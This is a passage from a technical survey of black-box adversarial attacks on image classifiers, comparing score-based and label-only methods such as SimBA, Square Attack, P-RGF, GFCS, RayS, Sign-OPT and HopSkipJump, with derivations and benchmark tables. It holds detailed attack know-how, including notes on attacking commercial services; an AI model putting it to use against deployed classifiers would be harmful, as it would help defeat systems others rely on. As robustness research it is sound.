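For local search, the attacker uses the same kind of directions, adding a small step and subtracting it instead if the objective rises. On a linear objective this takes 1.5 queries per direction on average, close to the figure that Guo and colleagues measured for SimBA. With T steps of length ε/√T, the total change has length ε. The average slope along a random direction is ‖v‖√(2/πd), ignoring its sign, so Q/1.5 steps lower the objective by about

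ε‖v‖ √(0.42Q / d).

With d = 150,528 and Q = 10,000, gradient estimation makes 18% of the progress that the true gradient would, and local search makes 17%. Progress is proportional to √Q for both methods, so going twice as far takes four times as many queries. Reaching 10% takes about 3,000 queries with gradient estimation and 3,500 with local search, and reaching 50% takes about 75,000 and 89,000.

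If the objective were truly linear, one query would be enough to measure each slope, and a local search could subtract a failed step without checking the result. The figures for 10,000 queries would be 26% and 21%. Estimation would still do better because it moves further along steep directions, whereas local search takes steps of equal length.

The local-search figure also depends on choosing a step size that suits the query budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, SimBA can take 625 steps, which use about 940 queries and achieve only 5% of what the true gradient would give.

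#### What the linear model leaves out

Real objectives are curved, so a gradient estimate made at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes. Local search always measures at the current image, and practical estimation attacks make a new estimate at every step. Curvature also wastes queries, because for some directions neither adding nor subtracting the direction helps. The calculation also ignores score rounding and the limits on pixel values.

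These percentages are not success rates, so an attack can succeed even when they are low. If using the true gradient could lower the margin by ten times as much as the attack needs, an estimate that achieves 10% of that reduction is enough. This is one reason attacks often succeed within a few hundred queries despite poor gradient estimates.

The dependence on d agrees with the general theory of zeroth-order optimisation, which studies methods that use only an objective's values. Nesterov and Spokoiny proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017) that such methods usually need at most about d times as many steps as methods with exact gradients. Duchi and colleagues found in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (2015) that estimating gradients from pairs of queries increases the error after a given number of steps by a factor of about √d. Because the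 error in their setting falls with the square root of the number of steps, reaching the same accuracy also takes about d times as many steps. They proved that no zeroth-order method can do much better in the worst case.

These results assume a convex objective, and a neural network's score generally isn't convex. The convergence result for random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues does not need convexity, and its constants lead to a similar conclusion. If the gradient is spread evenly over the image, the number of steps in the bound is proportional to d. If the gradient is concentrated at one pixel, the number of steps is (w/h)² times larger, where w is the width of the image and h the width of the square, because a small square seldom lands on that pixel.

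### When fewer directions help

Suppose the attacker searches only d′ perpendicular directions, which together hold a share s of the squared gradient. In both formulas, d becomes d′ and ‖v‖ becomes √s‖v‖. Estimation then lowers the objective by about ε‖v‖√(sQ/2d′), and local search by about ε‖v‖√(0.42sQ/d′). The restriction helps both methods whenever

s > d′/d,

that is, whenever the chosen directions hold more of the gradient than a random set of the same size would.

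The four-pixel objective from the previous section has a gradient of (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1). Requiring pixels 1 and 2 to change together, and likewise pixels 3 and 4, halves the number of directions to search. But this restriction hurts the attack because the slopes within each pair mostly cancel, leaving only 9% of the squared gradient. It would help if the gradient were (0.4, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1), since the same pairs would keep 91% of the squared gradient.

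Restricting the search also limits it to at most √s of what the full gradient would achieve, however many queries the attacker makes. If 9,408 directions held 30% of the squared gradient of a 224×224 image, 10,000 queries of estimation would achieve 40% instead of 18%. After about 19,000 queries, the attacker would know every slope in the set, and progress would stop at 55%. A small set is therefore best when queries are scarce, and a good attack widens the set if the search stalls.

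### Tiles

The simplest restriction is to divide the image into square tiles and change all the pixels in a tile by the same amount, separately for each colour. Tiles k pixels wide reduce the number of directions by a factor of k². This works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this for their Bandits attack. On 5,000 ImageNet images, they replaced each slope in the true gradient with the average over its tile, then measured the cosine between the averaged and original gradients. The cosine stayed fairly high even for large tiles. It equals √s, so by the rule above, tiles help when it exceeds 1/k, which is only 0.25 for tiles four pixels wide.

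Adding tiles to Bandits gave these results on an Inception-v3 classifier:

| Attack | ℓ∞ failures | ℓ∞ queries | ℓ2 failures | ℓ2 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits without tiles | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandits with tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

The query counts again cover only the images on which NES succeeded. The reported failure rates are probably too high. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published code did not scale the images correctly when it selected those the classifier got right. After fixing this, they measured an ℓ2 failure rate of 9.8% for the tiled attack on Inception-v3, and 10.2% instead of 17.2% on VGG-16. They didn't rerun the version without tiles, but the error would have affected it too.

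Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) added tiles to plain gradient estimation in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. Their 50×50 grid for each colour gave 7,500 directions, 20 to 36 times fewer than the full image, depending on the classifier. The average number of queries fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.0. The tiles probably missed a large part of the gradient, since a grid that captured all of it should have saved many more queries.

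### Waves and principal components

An attack can also search over smooth waves. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of mutually perpendicular wave patterns, ranging from broad gradations to fine texture. SimBA-DCT, the version of SimBA that searches these patterns, starts with the lowest frequencies. For a ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues began with 28 frequencies along each side of the image, which gives 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 directions, or 1.6% of the total.

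In the tests by Guo and colleagues, adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true-class probability for 98% of the sampled low-frequency directions, compared with 73% of single-pixel directions. The average fall was also steeper. Using low-frequency directions reduced the median number of queries from 944 to 582 for untargeted attacks, and from 7,038 to 4,854 for targeted ones.

The drawback is the limit described above, which probably explains why the targeted wave attack got stuck on a few images where searching over single pixels succeeded. The attack adds higher frequencies when it runs out of directions, but evidently it doesn't add enough of them soon enough. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the range of frequencies separately for each image.

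An attacker can calculate a set of directions from examples instead of assuming that broad waves are best. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions that capture most of the squared length of a collection of vectors. If the vectors are gradients of length 1, the first d′ components capture the largest average share s that any fixed set of d′ directions could for that collection.

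*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* used this kind of analysis to produce its list of surrogate-gradient directions, which generally did no better than cosine waves. The same experiment also tested the components of the images, which beat single pixels but not the gradient components. Directions in which photographs vary a lot are therefore useful, but they differ from the directions to which a classifier is sensitive.

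No fixed set of directions fits the surrogate gradients better than their own components, and cosine waves performed as well as those components, so there is little room for a better fixed set. This might not hold for a network with very different gradients, as the experiment covered only convolutional networks.

### Searching inside a generator

An autoencoder consists of two networks. One compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other, the decoder, turns the list back into an image. AutoZOOM can use a decoder to turn a short list into a full-sized perturbation, so the attacker estimates slopes only for the numbers in the list. Decoders are nonlinear, so the available directions change as the search moves, but the rule s > d′/d still applies near each point.

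It is hard to tell from the published results how much the autoencoder helps. Cheng and colleagues found that AutoZOOM averaged 1,589 to 2,443 queries on three ImageNet classifiers, with success rates of 85.4% to 96.2%. Plain gradient estimation over the full image did better on all three, with 673 to 1,309 queries and success rates of at least 97.7%. However, the test did not suit AutoZOOM well, because it required every adversarial example to stay within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the original image, whereas AutoZOOM first looks for any adversarial example and then shrinks the change.

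A more recent attack, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, searches inside Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation, the latent. The attack partly reverses this process for a photograph, then regenerates it over five steps. Before the first step and after each one, a score-based attack changes the latent, with a limit of 0.1 per number. Six search methods produced the following average accuracies on eleven classifiers, which started at 89.4%:

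| Search method | Accuracy with up to 360 queries | Accuracy with up to 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandits | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

SimBA's poor result is unsurprising because it changes one number at a time. With 360 queries it can alter at most 360 numbers, and because the change to each number is limited, it can't compensate with larger changes. NES and ZO-signSGD change the whole latent at every step. Squares may also be less useful here because the decoder already spreads each latent number over a patch of the image.

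These accuracies cannot be compared with those of ordinary pixel attacks, because no norm limits the final change to the image. Each query requires running the decoder as well as the target. On one type of graphics processor, an attack with 360 queries took about ten seconds per image.

The same paper also tried changing the numbers that encode the text prompt, an even more indirect set of directions. Changing only these left a ResNet-50 at 67.9% accuracy, while changing only the latent left it at 20.8%. Changing both left it at 13.9%. The prompt seems to control too little of the image to be enough by itself.

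Whether extra queries were better spent on the prompt or the latent depended on the attack. SimBA lowered average accuracy to 55.0% when it spent them on the prompt, compared with 70.8% when it spent a similar number on the latent. NES, ZO-signSGD and Bandits did better when they spent them on the latent.

### Why squares work

Square Attack does not use a fixed grid. A 50×50 square can go in any of 175 × 175 positions in a 224×224 image, so the search can fit its squares to the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the parts of their design separately on a ResNet-50, with 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on all the images it attacked:

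| Pixels changed together | Signs | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

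Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, compared with 73 for changing squares of constant colour. The initial size of the squares mattered much less. The average stayed below 140 queries for starting areas from 1.25% to 40% of the image.

Using one sign per colour saved only 15% of the queries when the pixels were scattered, but 52% when they formed a square. This fits the idea that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. If all the slopes in an h×h square are equal, changing every pixel by the same amount has a total effect proportional to h². If the signs are chosen independently, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically proportional to h. A shared sign doesn't have this advantage for scattered pixels, because their slopes are less likely to be similar.

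Squares also helped when the signs were independent, reducing the average from 401 queries to 153. Similar slopes cannot explain this gain. On a linear objective, grouping pixels with independent signs would not help on average and could be slightly worse, so the gain must come from something the linear model leaves out.

#### The argument from filters

Andriushchenko and colleagues offer an explanation based on convolutional networks. The first layer of such a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. To change an output as much as possible, the attacker must be able to alter every pixel that contributes to it.

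They prove that among shapes of equal area, a square (or the nearest shape to one) has the most positions where a filter fits entirely inside. With 36 pixels and a 3×3 filter, a 6×6 square has 16 such positions, a 4×9 rectangle has 14, and a 2×18 strip has none. Scattered pixels would almost never cover a whole filter.

This explains why the pixels should be close together, but not why they should have the same colour. A perturbation changes a filter's output most when its signs match those of the filter's weights. A filter that detects edges may have weights that sum to zero, in which case adding the same amount to every pixel under it would not change its output. The comparison with rectangles is also weaker than it looks, because their areas varied at random and matched the square's only on average.

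#### Does it apply to vision transformers?

Many vision transformers divide the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. This step is equivalent to applying a filter that moves 16 pixels at a time instead of one. A randomly placed 50×50 square then covers about five whole patches, but contains 2,304 positions of an ordinary 3×3 filter. Square Attack shrinks its squares to about 13×13 pixels after 1,000 steps, after which they are too small to cover a whole patch.

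The argument from filters is therefore much weaker for transformers, but squares could still work well on them if neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. Square Attack had a perfect success rate against ViT-B/16 in Tariolle and Yger's experiment, which shows that squares can succeed on a transformer, but not that they work better than other shapes.

The diffusion-based attack provides some indirect evidence, since its targets included four transformers and five convolutional networks. With 360 queries, accuracy was higher under Square Attack than under NES, by about 16 percentage points on the convolutional networks and about 13 on the transformers. Squares were therefore at no greater disadvantage on transformers than on convolutional networks. But these squares were in the latent, so repeating the ResNet-50 test on a transformer would give a clearer answer.

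### Borrowing directions from a surrogate

Computing a surrogate model's gradient requires no queries to the target, and the gradient can be different for every image. If it has a cosine of α with the target's gradient, a step along it makes α times as much progress as an equal step along the true gradient. By the formula for gradient estimation, reaching the same cosine without the surrogate would take 2α²d queries. For a 224×224 image, that is about 750 queries for a cosine of 0.05 and about 3,000 for a cosine of 0.1.

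#### How far to trust it

P-RGF, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, mixes the surrogate's gradient into each random direction. If g is the surrogate gradient scaled to length 1, and r is a random direction perpendicular to it, the attack probes along

u = √λ g + √(1 − λ) r.

The attack does not use the surrogate when λ = 0, and uses only the surrogate when λ = 1. Cheng and colleagues derive the best λ from the cosine α, d and the number of probes. For 50 probes on a 224×224 image, λ should be 0 if α is below about 0.003, and 1 if α is above about 0.026. When λ is 1, P-RGF takes the surrogate's gradient as its estimate and needs none of the 50 probes.

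Accepting a direction with such a low cosine is reasonable because an estimate from 50 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.018. An attacker could instead measure the surrogate direction and the random ones separately and combine the results. If the surrogate direction has a cosine of 0.05, the combined estimate would have a cosine of only 0.053, a small gain for 50 queries.

The attacker does not know α, but can estimate it by dividing the slope along the surrogate's gradient by the length of the target's gradient. One query gives the slope. Ten random probes, repeated every ten steps, give the length with an error of typically around 20%, which is small enough for this decision.

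Cheng and colleagues used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and attacked three other ImageNet classifiers with an ℓ2 budget. The average numbers of queries were:

| Directions probed | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Random, with tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Mixed with surrogate gradient | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Surrogate gradient and tiles | 649 | 250 | 232 |

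All success rates were between 97.7% and 100%. A fixed λ of 0.5 saved only 5% to 15% of the queries, so adjusting λ during the attack is important. The surrogate was most useful at the start, and its gradient became less similar to the target's as the image changed.

Tiles can matter more than the surrogate when the target has a defence. Cheng and colleagues also attacked classifiers protected by JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, or a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The success rates within 10,000 queries were:

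| Directions probed | JPEG compression | Random resizing | Noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
| Random, with tiles | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Mixed with surrogate gradient | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| Surrogate gradient and tiles | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |

The surrogate alone added only one percentage point against noise removal, while tiles added 33. This is probably because noise removal and JPEG compression remove fine detail more thoroughly than broad patches of colour.

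#### Trying the surrogate first

Other attacks test the surrogate's direction as a local search would. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced SWITCH, which first moves along the surrogate's gradient. If this makes the objective worse, SWITCH tries the opposite direction, which would improve a linear objective. If both fail, the basic version takes the less harmful step, while an extended version estimates the gradient again from about 50 random probes.

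Ma and colleagues tested SWITCH on small images, where that fallback works better than it would on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so 50 random directions give a cosine of about 0.13, seven times as high as for a 224×224 image.

GFCS, from the paper that compared principal components, has a different fallback. It first tries the gradient of each surrogate in turn, with both signs, and keeps a step only if it improves the margin. If every surrogate fails, it takes a weighted sum of a surrogate's logits, with a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, and uses the gradient of that sum as its next direction. It repeats this until a direction improves the margin, then returns to the ordinary surrogate gradients.

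For an ImageNet surrogate, these fallback directions all lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, one for each class, compared with 268,203 for Inception-v3's input. For small changes, this space contains every direction to which the surrogate's logits respond. If the two networks have learned similar features, the target should respond to many of the same directions.

The test used 2,000 images per target, an ℓ2 budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. With a ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, GFCS succeeded on 98.6% to 99.9% of images. The other columns show the success rates without the fallback:

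| Target | Median queries, GFCS | Surrogate gradient only | Gradients of four surrogates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 38.3% | 80.2% |

Most images need only a few steps along a surrogate's gradient, but without the fallback the attack gets stuck on many of the others. Using several surrogates prevents many of these failures.

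Better directions also need larger steps. An older attack that uses only the random class weights had a default step size of 0.2. Raising it to 2 reduced the median number of queries on VGG-16 from 117 to 15. The ℓ2 budget in this experiment was about 12, so steps of 0.2 would be too small for a search that can finish in ten steps. They would suit a search that needs thousands.

The subspace attack (2019), by Yiwen Guo, Ziang Yan and Changshui Zhang, runs a Bandits-style estimator on surrogate gradients. It randomly switches off parts of the surrogates to produce a wider range of directions. MCG, from *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023), trains a network on earlier attacks to generate a perturbation for each new image. The attacker can adjust this network using the target's responses, then pass the perturbation to an ordinary query attack.

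### When the surrogate is unlike the target

Ma and colleagues warn that surrogate gradients are often misleading in targeted attacks and when the surrogate and target have very different structures. The ImageNet results above do not test this warning properly, because the surrogates and targets were all convolutional networks trained on the same images. GFCS did best on ResNet-50, the target most similar to its surrogate, and worst on Inception-v3. But Inception-v3 also took the most queries when Cheng and colleagues attacked it without a surrogate, so its dissimilarity to the GFCS surrogate may not explain the difference.

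The number of queries wasted on a poor surrogate depends on the attack's fallback. P-RGF can set λ to 0 and continue as an ordinary gradient-estimation attack. Its checks take about two extra queries per step, which adds roughly 4% with 50 probes. With a poor surrogate, the extended version of SWITCH would waste two queries before each new estimate.

Useless surrogates would hurt GFCS more. With four of them, it would use eight queries before each fallback, and the fallback directions come from the same surrogates. An attacker who doubts the surrogates could add cosine waves or squares as a last resort.

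Query counts also leave out the work of obtaining a surrogate. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that training one for ImageNet takes a lot of computing. For common tasks, an attacker can use a ready-made model instead, but there may be none for a private classifier trained on unusual data.

An evaluator who owns the target can measure α by comparing the surrogate's gradients with the target's on a few dozen images. On a 224×224 image, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.02 gives only as much information about the gradient as about 120 queries would, so tiles or squares may be a better choice. But if the target masks its gradients, the measured cosine may be low even for a good surrogate. In that case, the evaluator should measure how much a step along the surrogate's gradient lowers the margin.

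## When the classifier returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the top label cannot compute the true-class probability, the cross-entropy or the margin. A single label gives only an objective that is 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. This objective is flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. Away from the boundary, local search finds no improvement and the estimated gradient is zero. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) identifies this discontinuity as the main difficulty of decision-based attacks.

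### Distances instead of scores

Decision-based attacks replace the missing score with a distance. Some start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, such as heavy noise or a photograph of something else, and bring it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Others choose a direction θ from the original image x and measure how far they must go before the label changes:

g(θ) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + rθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label.

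A targeted attack uses the target label instead. If the label never changes along θ, the distance g(θ) is infinite. The direction with the smallest g(θ) leads to the nearest adversarial example.

The two-pixel landscape from the first section shows why this helps. The altitude was 0.10 at the start, rose by 0.3 per unit to the east and fell by 0.6 per unit to the north. Suppose the attacker now learns only whether the altitude is below zero. The label changes after 0.167 units to the north, 0.157 to the north-west and 0.149 in the steepest downhill direction. This distance changes smoothly with the direction, so the attacker again has a number to minimise.

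Ilyas and colleagues used a different substitute in their label-only attack. They added random noise to many copies of an image and counted how often the classifier returned the target label. This count also gives a smooth objective, but each evaluation takes many queries.

### Finding the boundary by halving

To measure a distance, the attacker needs one point with the right label and one with a wrong label, and then repeatedly tests the midpoint. In the two-pixel example, suppose a move of 0.8 to the north is known to give a wrong label:

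| Query | Distance north | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Wrong | 0 and 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Wrong | 0 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Right | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | Right | 0.15 and 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.175 | Wrong | 0.15 and 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.1625 | Right | 0.1625 and 0.175 |
| 7 | 0.16875 | Wrong | 0.1625 and 0.16875 |

The attacker keeps 0.16875, the closest tested point with a wrong label. Narrowing an interval of width w to a tolerance τ takes log₂(w/τ) queries, rounded up. Seven queries narrowed the interval from 0.8 to 0.00625, and three more would bring it below 0.001. If the search starts at an ℓ2 distance of 50 from an ImageNet photograph, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes 13 queries. If the line crosses the boundary several times, binary search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.

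Checking whether a new direction beats the best one so far takes only one query. The attacker moves along the new direction by the shortest distance to the boundary found so far and queries the classifier there. If the label is still correct, the new direction is no better, assuming the line crosses the boundary only once.

### Random walks and arcs

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), was one of the first decision-based attacks. It starts from a mislabelled image and repeatedly makes a small random move, first sideways, at about the same distance from the original image, and then slightly towards it. The attack keeps the new image if the label is still wrong. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, attribute the Boundary Attack's slowness to random sampling that ignores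 what earlier queries revealed. The later Evolutionary attack still samples at random but favours the kinds of change that have worked before.

SurFree (2021) uses geometry to get a larger reduction in distance from each direction. It takes a flat slice through the original image O and the current boundary point B that also contains a new direction. If the boundary is flat, it appears in this slice as a straight line through B. If F is the point on that line nearest to O, the angle OFB is a right angle, so by Thales's theorem F lies on the circle with diameter OB. The classifier mislabels the points on the arc from B to F and gives the correct label from F to O, so a binary search along the arc finds F. If the angle between OB and OF is 30°, moving from B to F reduces the distance to O from 10 to 8.66.

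In a large image, the angle is usually tiny because a random direction has little to do with the boundary's orientation. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from the original, searching k random directions perpendicular to one another brings the attack to a distance of about D√(d/k), where d is again the number of values in the image. For a 224×224 colour image, the attack would still be about 12 times as far from the original as the nearest adversarial example after 1,000 directions. CGBA (2023) therefore combines gradient estimation with geometric search. It estimates the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, uses that estimate to choose its slice, and then searches along a semicircle.

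### RayS: flipping signs and comparing distances

RayS, by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu (2020), looks for the smallest ℓ∞ change. It considers only directions that change every number by the same amount, up or down. It starts with all the signs positive and flips blocks of them in almost the same order as SignHunter, but keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary.

Suppose an image has four pixels, all at 0.5, and the hidden margin is

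0.08 − 0.4d₁ − 0.2d₂ + 0.3d₃ + 0.1d₄.

With a tolerance of 0.001, the search goes as follows:

| Signs | Distance to boundary | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.4 | 10 | Start |
| − − − − | Never reached | 1 | Reject |
| − − + + | Never reached | 1 | Reject |
| + + − − | 0.08 | 10 | Keep |

The first direction takes one query at the edge of the pixel range and nine halvings. Each rejected direction takes one query, made at the best distance so far. The last direction passes that check, so the attack measures its distance with nine more halvings. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could stop after 15 queries in total, because the second halving for the last direction produces a mislabelled image at a distance of 0.1.

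The original RayS algorithm measures an exact distance only for candidates that pass its one-query check, although *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as doing so for every candidate. ADBA (2025) also saves queries on the candidates that pass. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both versions at the current distance. If only one gets a wrong label, ADBA keeps that one. If both do, it shortens the distance until one stops fooling the classifier or it reaches a limit of, for example, eight steps.

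Liu and colleagues also try to show that RayS approximates the fast gradient sign method, but their two theorems are weaker evidence for RayS than the experiments. The first theorem concerns sign lists drawn independently at random, whereas RayS builds on each improvement. The theorem's sample size for a cosine of just 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is about 1.5 × 10¹³, which the paper misprints as 1.5¹³, or about 195. The second theorem covers the version with blocks and gives a useful bound only if the total error in choosing blocks stays small over all the rounds.

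Bayesian optimisation is another way to search with few queries. It fits a statistical model to past replies and uses that model to choose the next image. In a test by Suya and colleagues on Inception-v3, Bayesian optimisation had a higher success rate than RayS for the same small number of queries, up to its limit of 1,000. But RayS did much better for the same computing time, because the statistical model becomes slower as replies accumulate.

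### OPT and Sign-OPT

Minhao Cheng and colleagues (2019) estimated the gradient of the distance g(θ). Their OPT attack uses the random-direction estimator from the section on gradient estimation, but each measurement of g(θ) requires a binary search precise enough to detect the very small difference in distance between two nearby directions.

Sign-OPT (2020), by some of the same researchers, changes θ slightly and checks only whether the distance to the boundary has become shorter. It moves the old distance along the new direction and makes one query; a wrong label means the boundary is closer that way. In the two-pixel example, moving 0.167 units north-west instead of north gives a wrong label, so north-west is better. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random directions this way, multiplies each by the sign of the change in distance, and uses the sum to adjust θ. If each binary search took ten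 queries, OPT would need about 2,000 queries for the same directions, compared with 200 for Sign-OPT.

### From yes-or-no answers to the boundary's normal

HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), starts from a boundary point b. To estimate the boundary's normal there, it queries b + δu for many random unit vectors u and records +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the right one. It then moves along the estimated normal into the mislabelled region and uses a binary search to return to the boundary on the line towards the original input.

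Let n be the normal, pointing into the mislabelled region, and split u into a part an along n and a part w perpendicular to it. If the boundary is flat near b, the recorded answer is the sign of a. Multiplying the direction by its answer gives

sign(a)u = |a|n + sign(a)w.

For any value of a, w and −w are equally likely, so the second term averages to zero. The first term is never negative, so the average of all these vectors points along n. After B perpendicular probes, the average has length 1/√B, and its component along n is about √(2/πd). Its cosine with the normal is therefore about

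√(2B/πd) ≈ 0.8√(B/d).

At the boundary point found by halving in the two-pixel example, probes of length 0.01 give:

| Direction u | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Right | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Wrong | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Wrong | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | Wrong | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The first two contributions sum to (−1, 1), which is 18° from the true normal. All four sum to (−1.2, 2.4), which happens to point exactly along the true normal.

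Probes of length 0.001 would all have returned a wrong label here, because the binary search stopped slightly inside the mislabelled region. In a 224×224 colour image, a probe typically moves only about 1/388 of its length perpendicular to the boundary, so the search has to end correspondingly closer to it. HopSkipJump also subtracts the average answer from each answer, which reduces the error when most answers are the same. Probes can't simply be made longer, because the boundary curves. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower limit on the cosine, but for an image of this size the limit is positive only if the curvature shifts the boundary by less than about 0.3% of the probe's length.

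The cosine after 100 probes is about 0.021, compared with 0.018 for a score-based attack that uses 100 queries on opposite pairs. The margin at the boundary is already known to be zero, so one query per direction is enough, and reducing each slope to its sign lowers the cosine by only about 20%. The main disadvantage of seeing only labels is that the probes work only at the boundary. The first boundary point may be far from the original, and the normal there may differ from the normal near the closest adversarial example.

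#### Probing fewer directions

QEBA is HopSkipJump with its probes restricted to a smaller set of directions. Li and colleagues tried three sets of 9,408 directions: a coarse grid smoothly interpolated to the size of the image, low-frequency waves, and the principal components of gradients from five surrogate models. If the chosen directions contain a fraction s of the gradient's squared length, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients becomes 0.8√(sB/d′), where B is the number of probes and d′ is the number of directions.

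For s = 0.25 and 100 probes, the paper reports that the cosine rises to about 0.06. This is above the limit of 0.052 from the paper's theorem, and the formula gives 0.041. A cosine of 0.041 is still twice the value without the restriction, so the attack needs only a quarter of the probes for the same accuracy.

They tested targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images, counting a success when the ℓ2 distance fell below about 12.3:

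| Queries | HopSkipJump | Coarse grid | Low frequencies | Gradient components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Computing the components required gradients for 280,000 images, but they did no better than the grid or the waves. Li and colleagues chose HopSkipJump as their baseline because it had beaten the Boundary Attack and OPT by a wide margin.

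For commercial services, the attack rounded each probe to an ordinary 8-bit image before sending it, and based its estimate on the change that remained after rounding. Otherwise, it would have matched each label to a direction it hadn't tested.

### How close the attacks get

Xu and colleagues compared many of these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network with 299×299 images, and Swin is a transformer with 224×224 images:

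| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| Evolutionary | 42.7 | 10.8 | 49.2 | 15.7 |
| SurFree | 38.5 | 13.8 | 34.3 | 13.1 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| CGBA-H | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
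| ARS-OPT, fewer directions | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

CGBA-H is a variant of CGBA. ARS-OPT adds momentum to Sign-OPT and estimates the gradient at a direction slightly ahead of the current one. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from surrogate models.

Momentum helped on Swin, but on Inception-v4 ARS-OPT finished slightly behind Sign-OPT. Restricting the directions helped more, reducing the final distance from 9.3 to 3.9 on Inception-v4 and from 7.2 to 4.0 on Swin. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, this restricted version also reached the smallest distances, 7.4 and 3.8, ahead of the versions with surrogates.

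Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised ARS-OPT converges at a rate of 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance g is a smooth and convex function of the direction θ, which is impossible except in trivial cases. Changing the length of θ does not change the distance, and a smooth function with this property can be convex around a point only if its gradient there is zero. The theorem therefore does not apply while the attacker can still improve the direction, so the evidence for ARS-OPT is experimental.

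### Is estimation better for shrinking, and search for fixed budgets?

Suya and colleagues say that gradient estimation does better when the aim is to minimize the perturbation, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better with a fixed perturbation budget, especially in ℓ∞. They base this on earlier papers, not on their own experiments, and newer results support only part of it.

The best attack for finding small ℓ2 changes depends on the number of queries. On both Inception-v4 and Swin, SurFree was ahead of HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries but behind them after 10,000. The Evolutionary attack, which does not estimate gradients, stayed slightly ahead of HopSkipJump at every budget on Inception-v4, but not on Swin.

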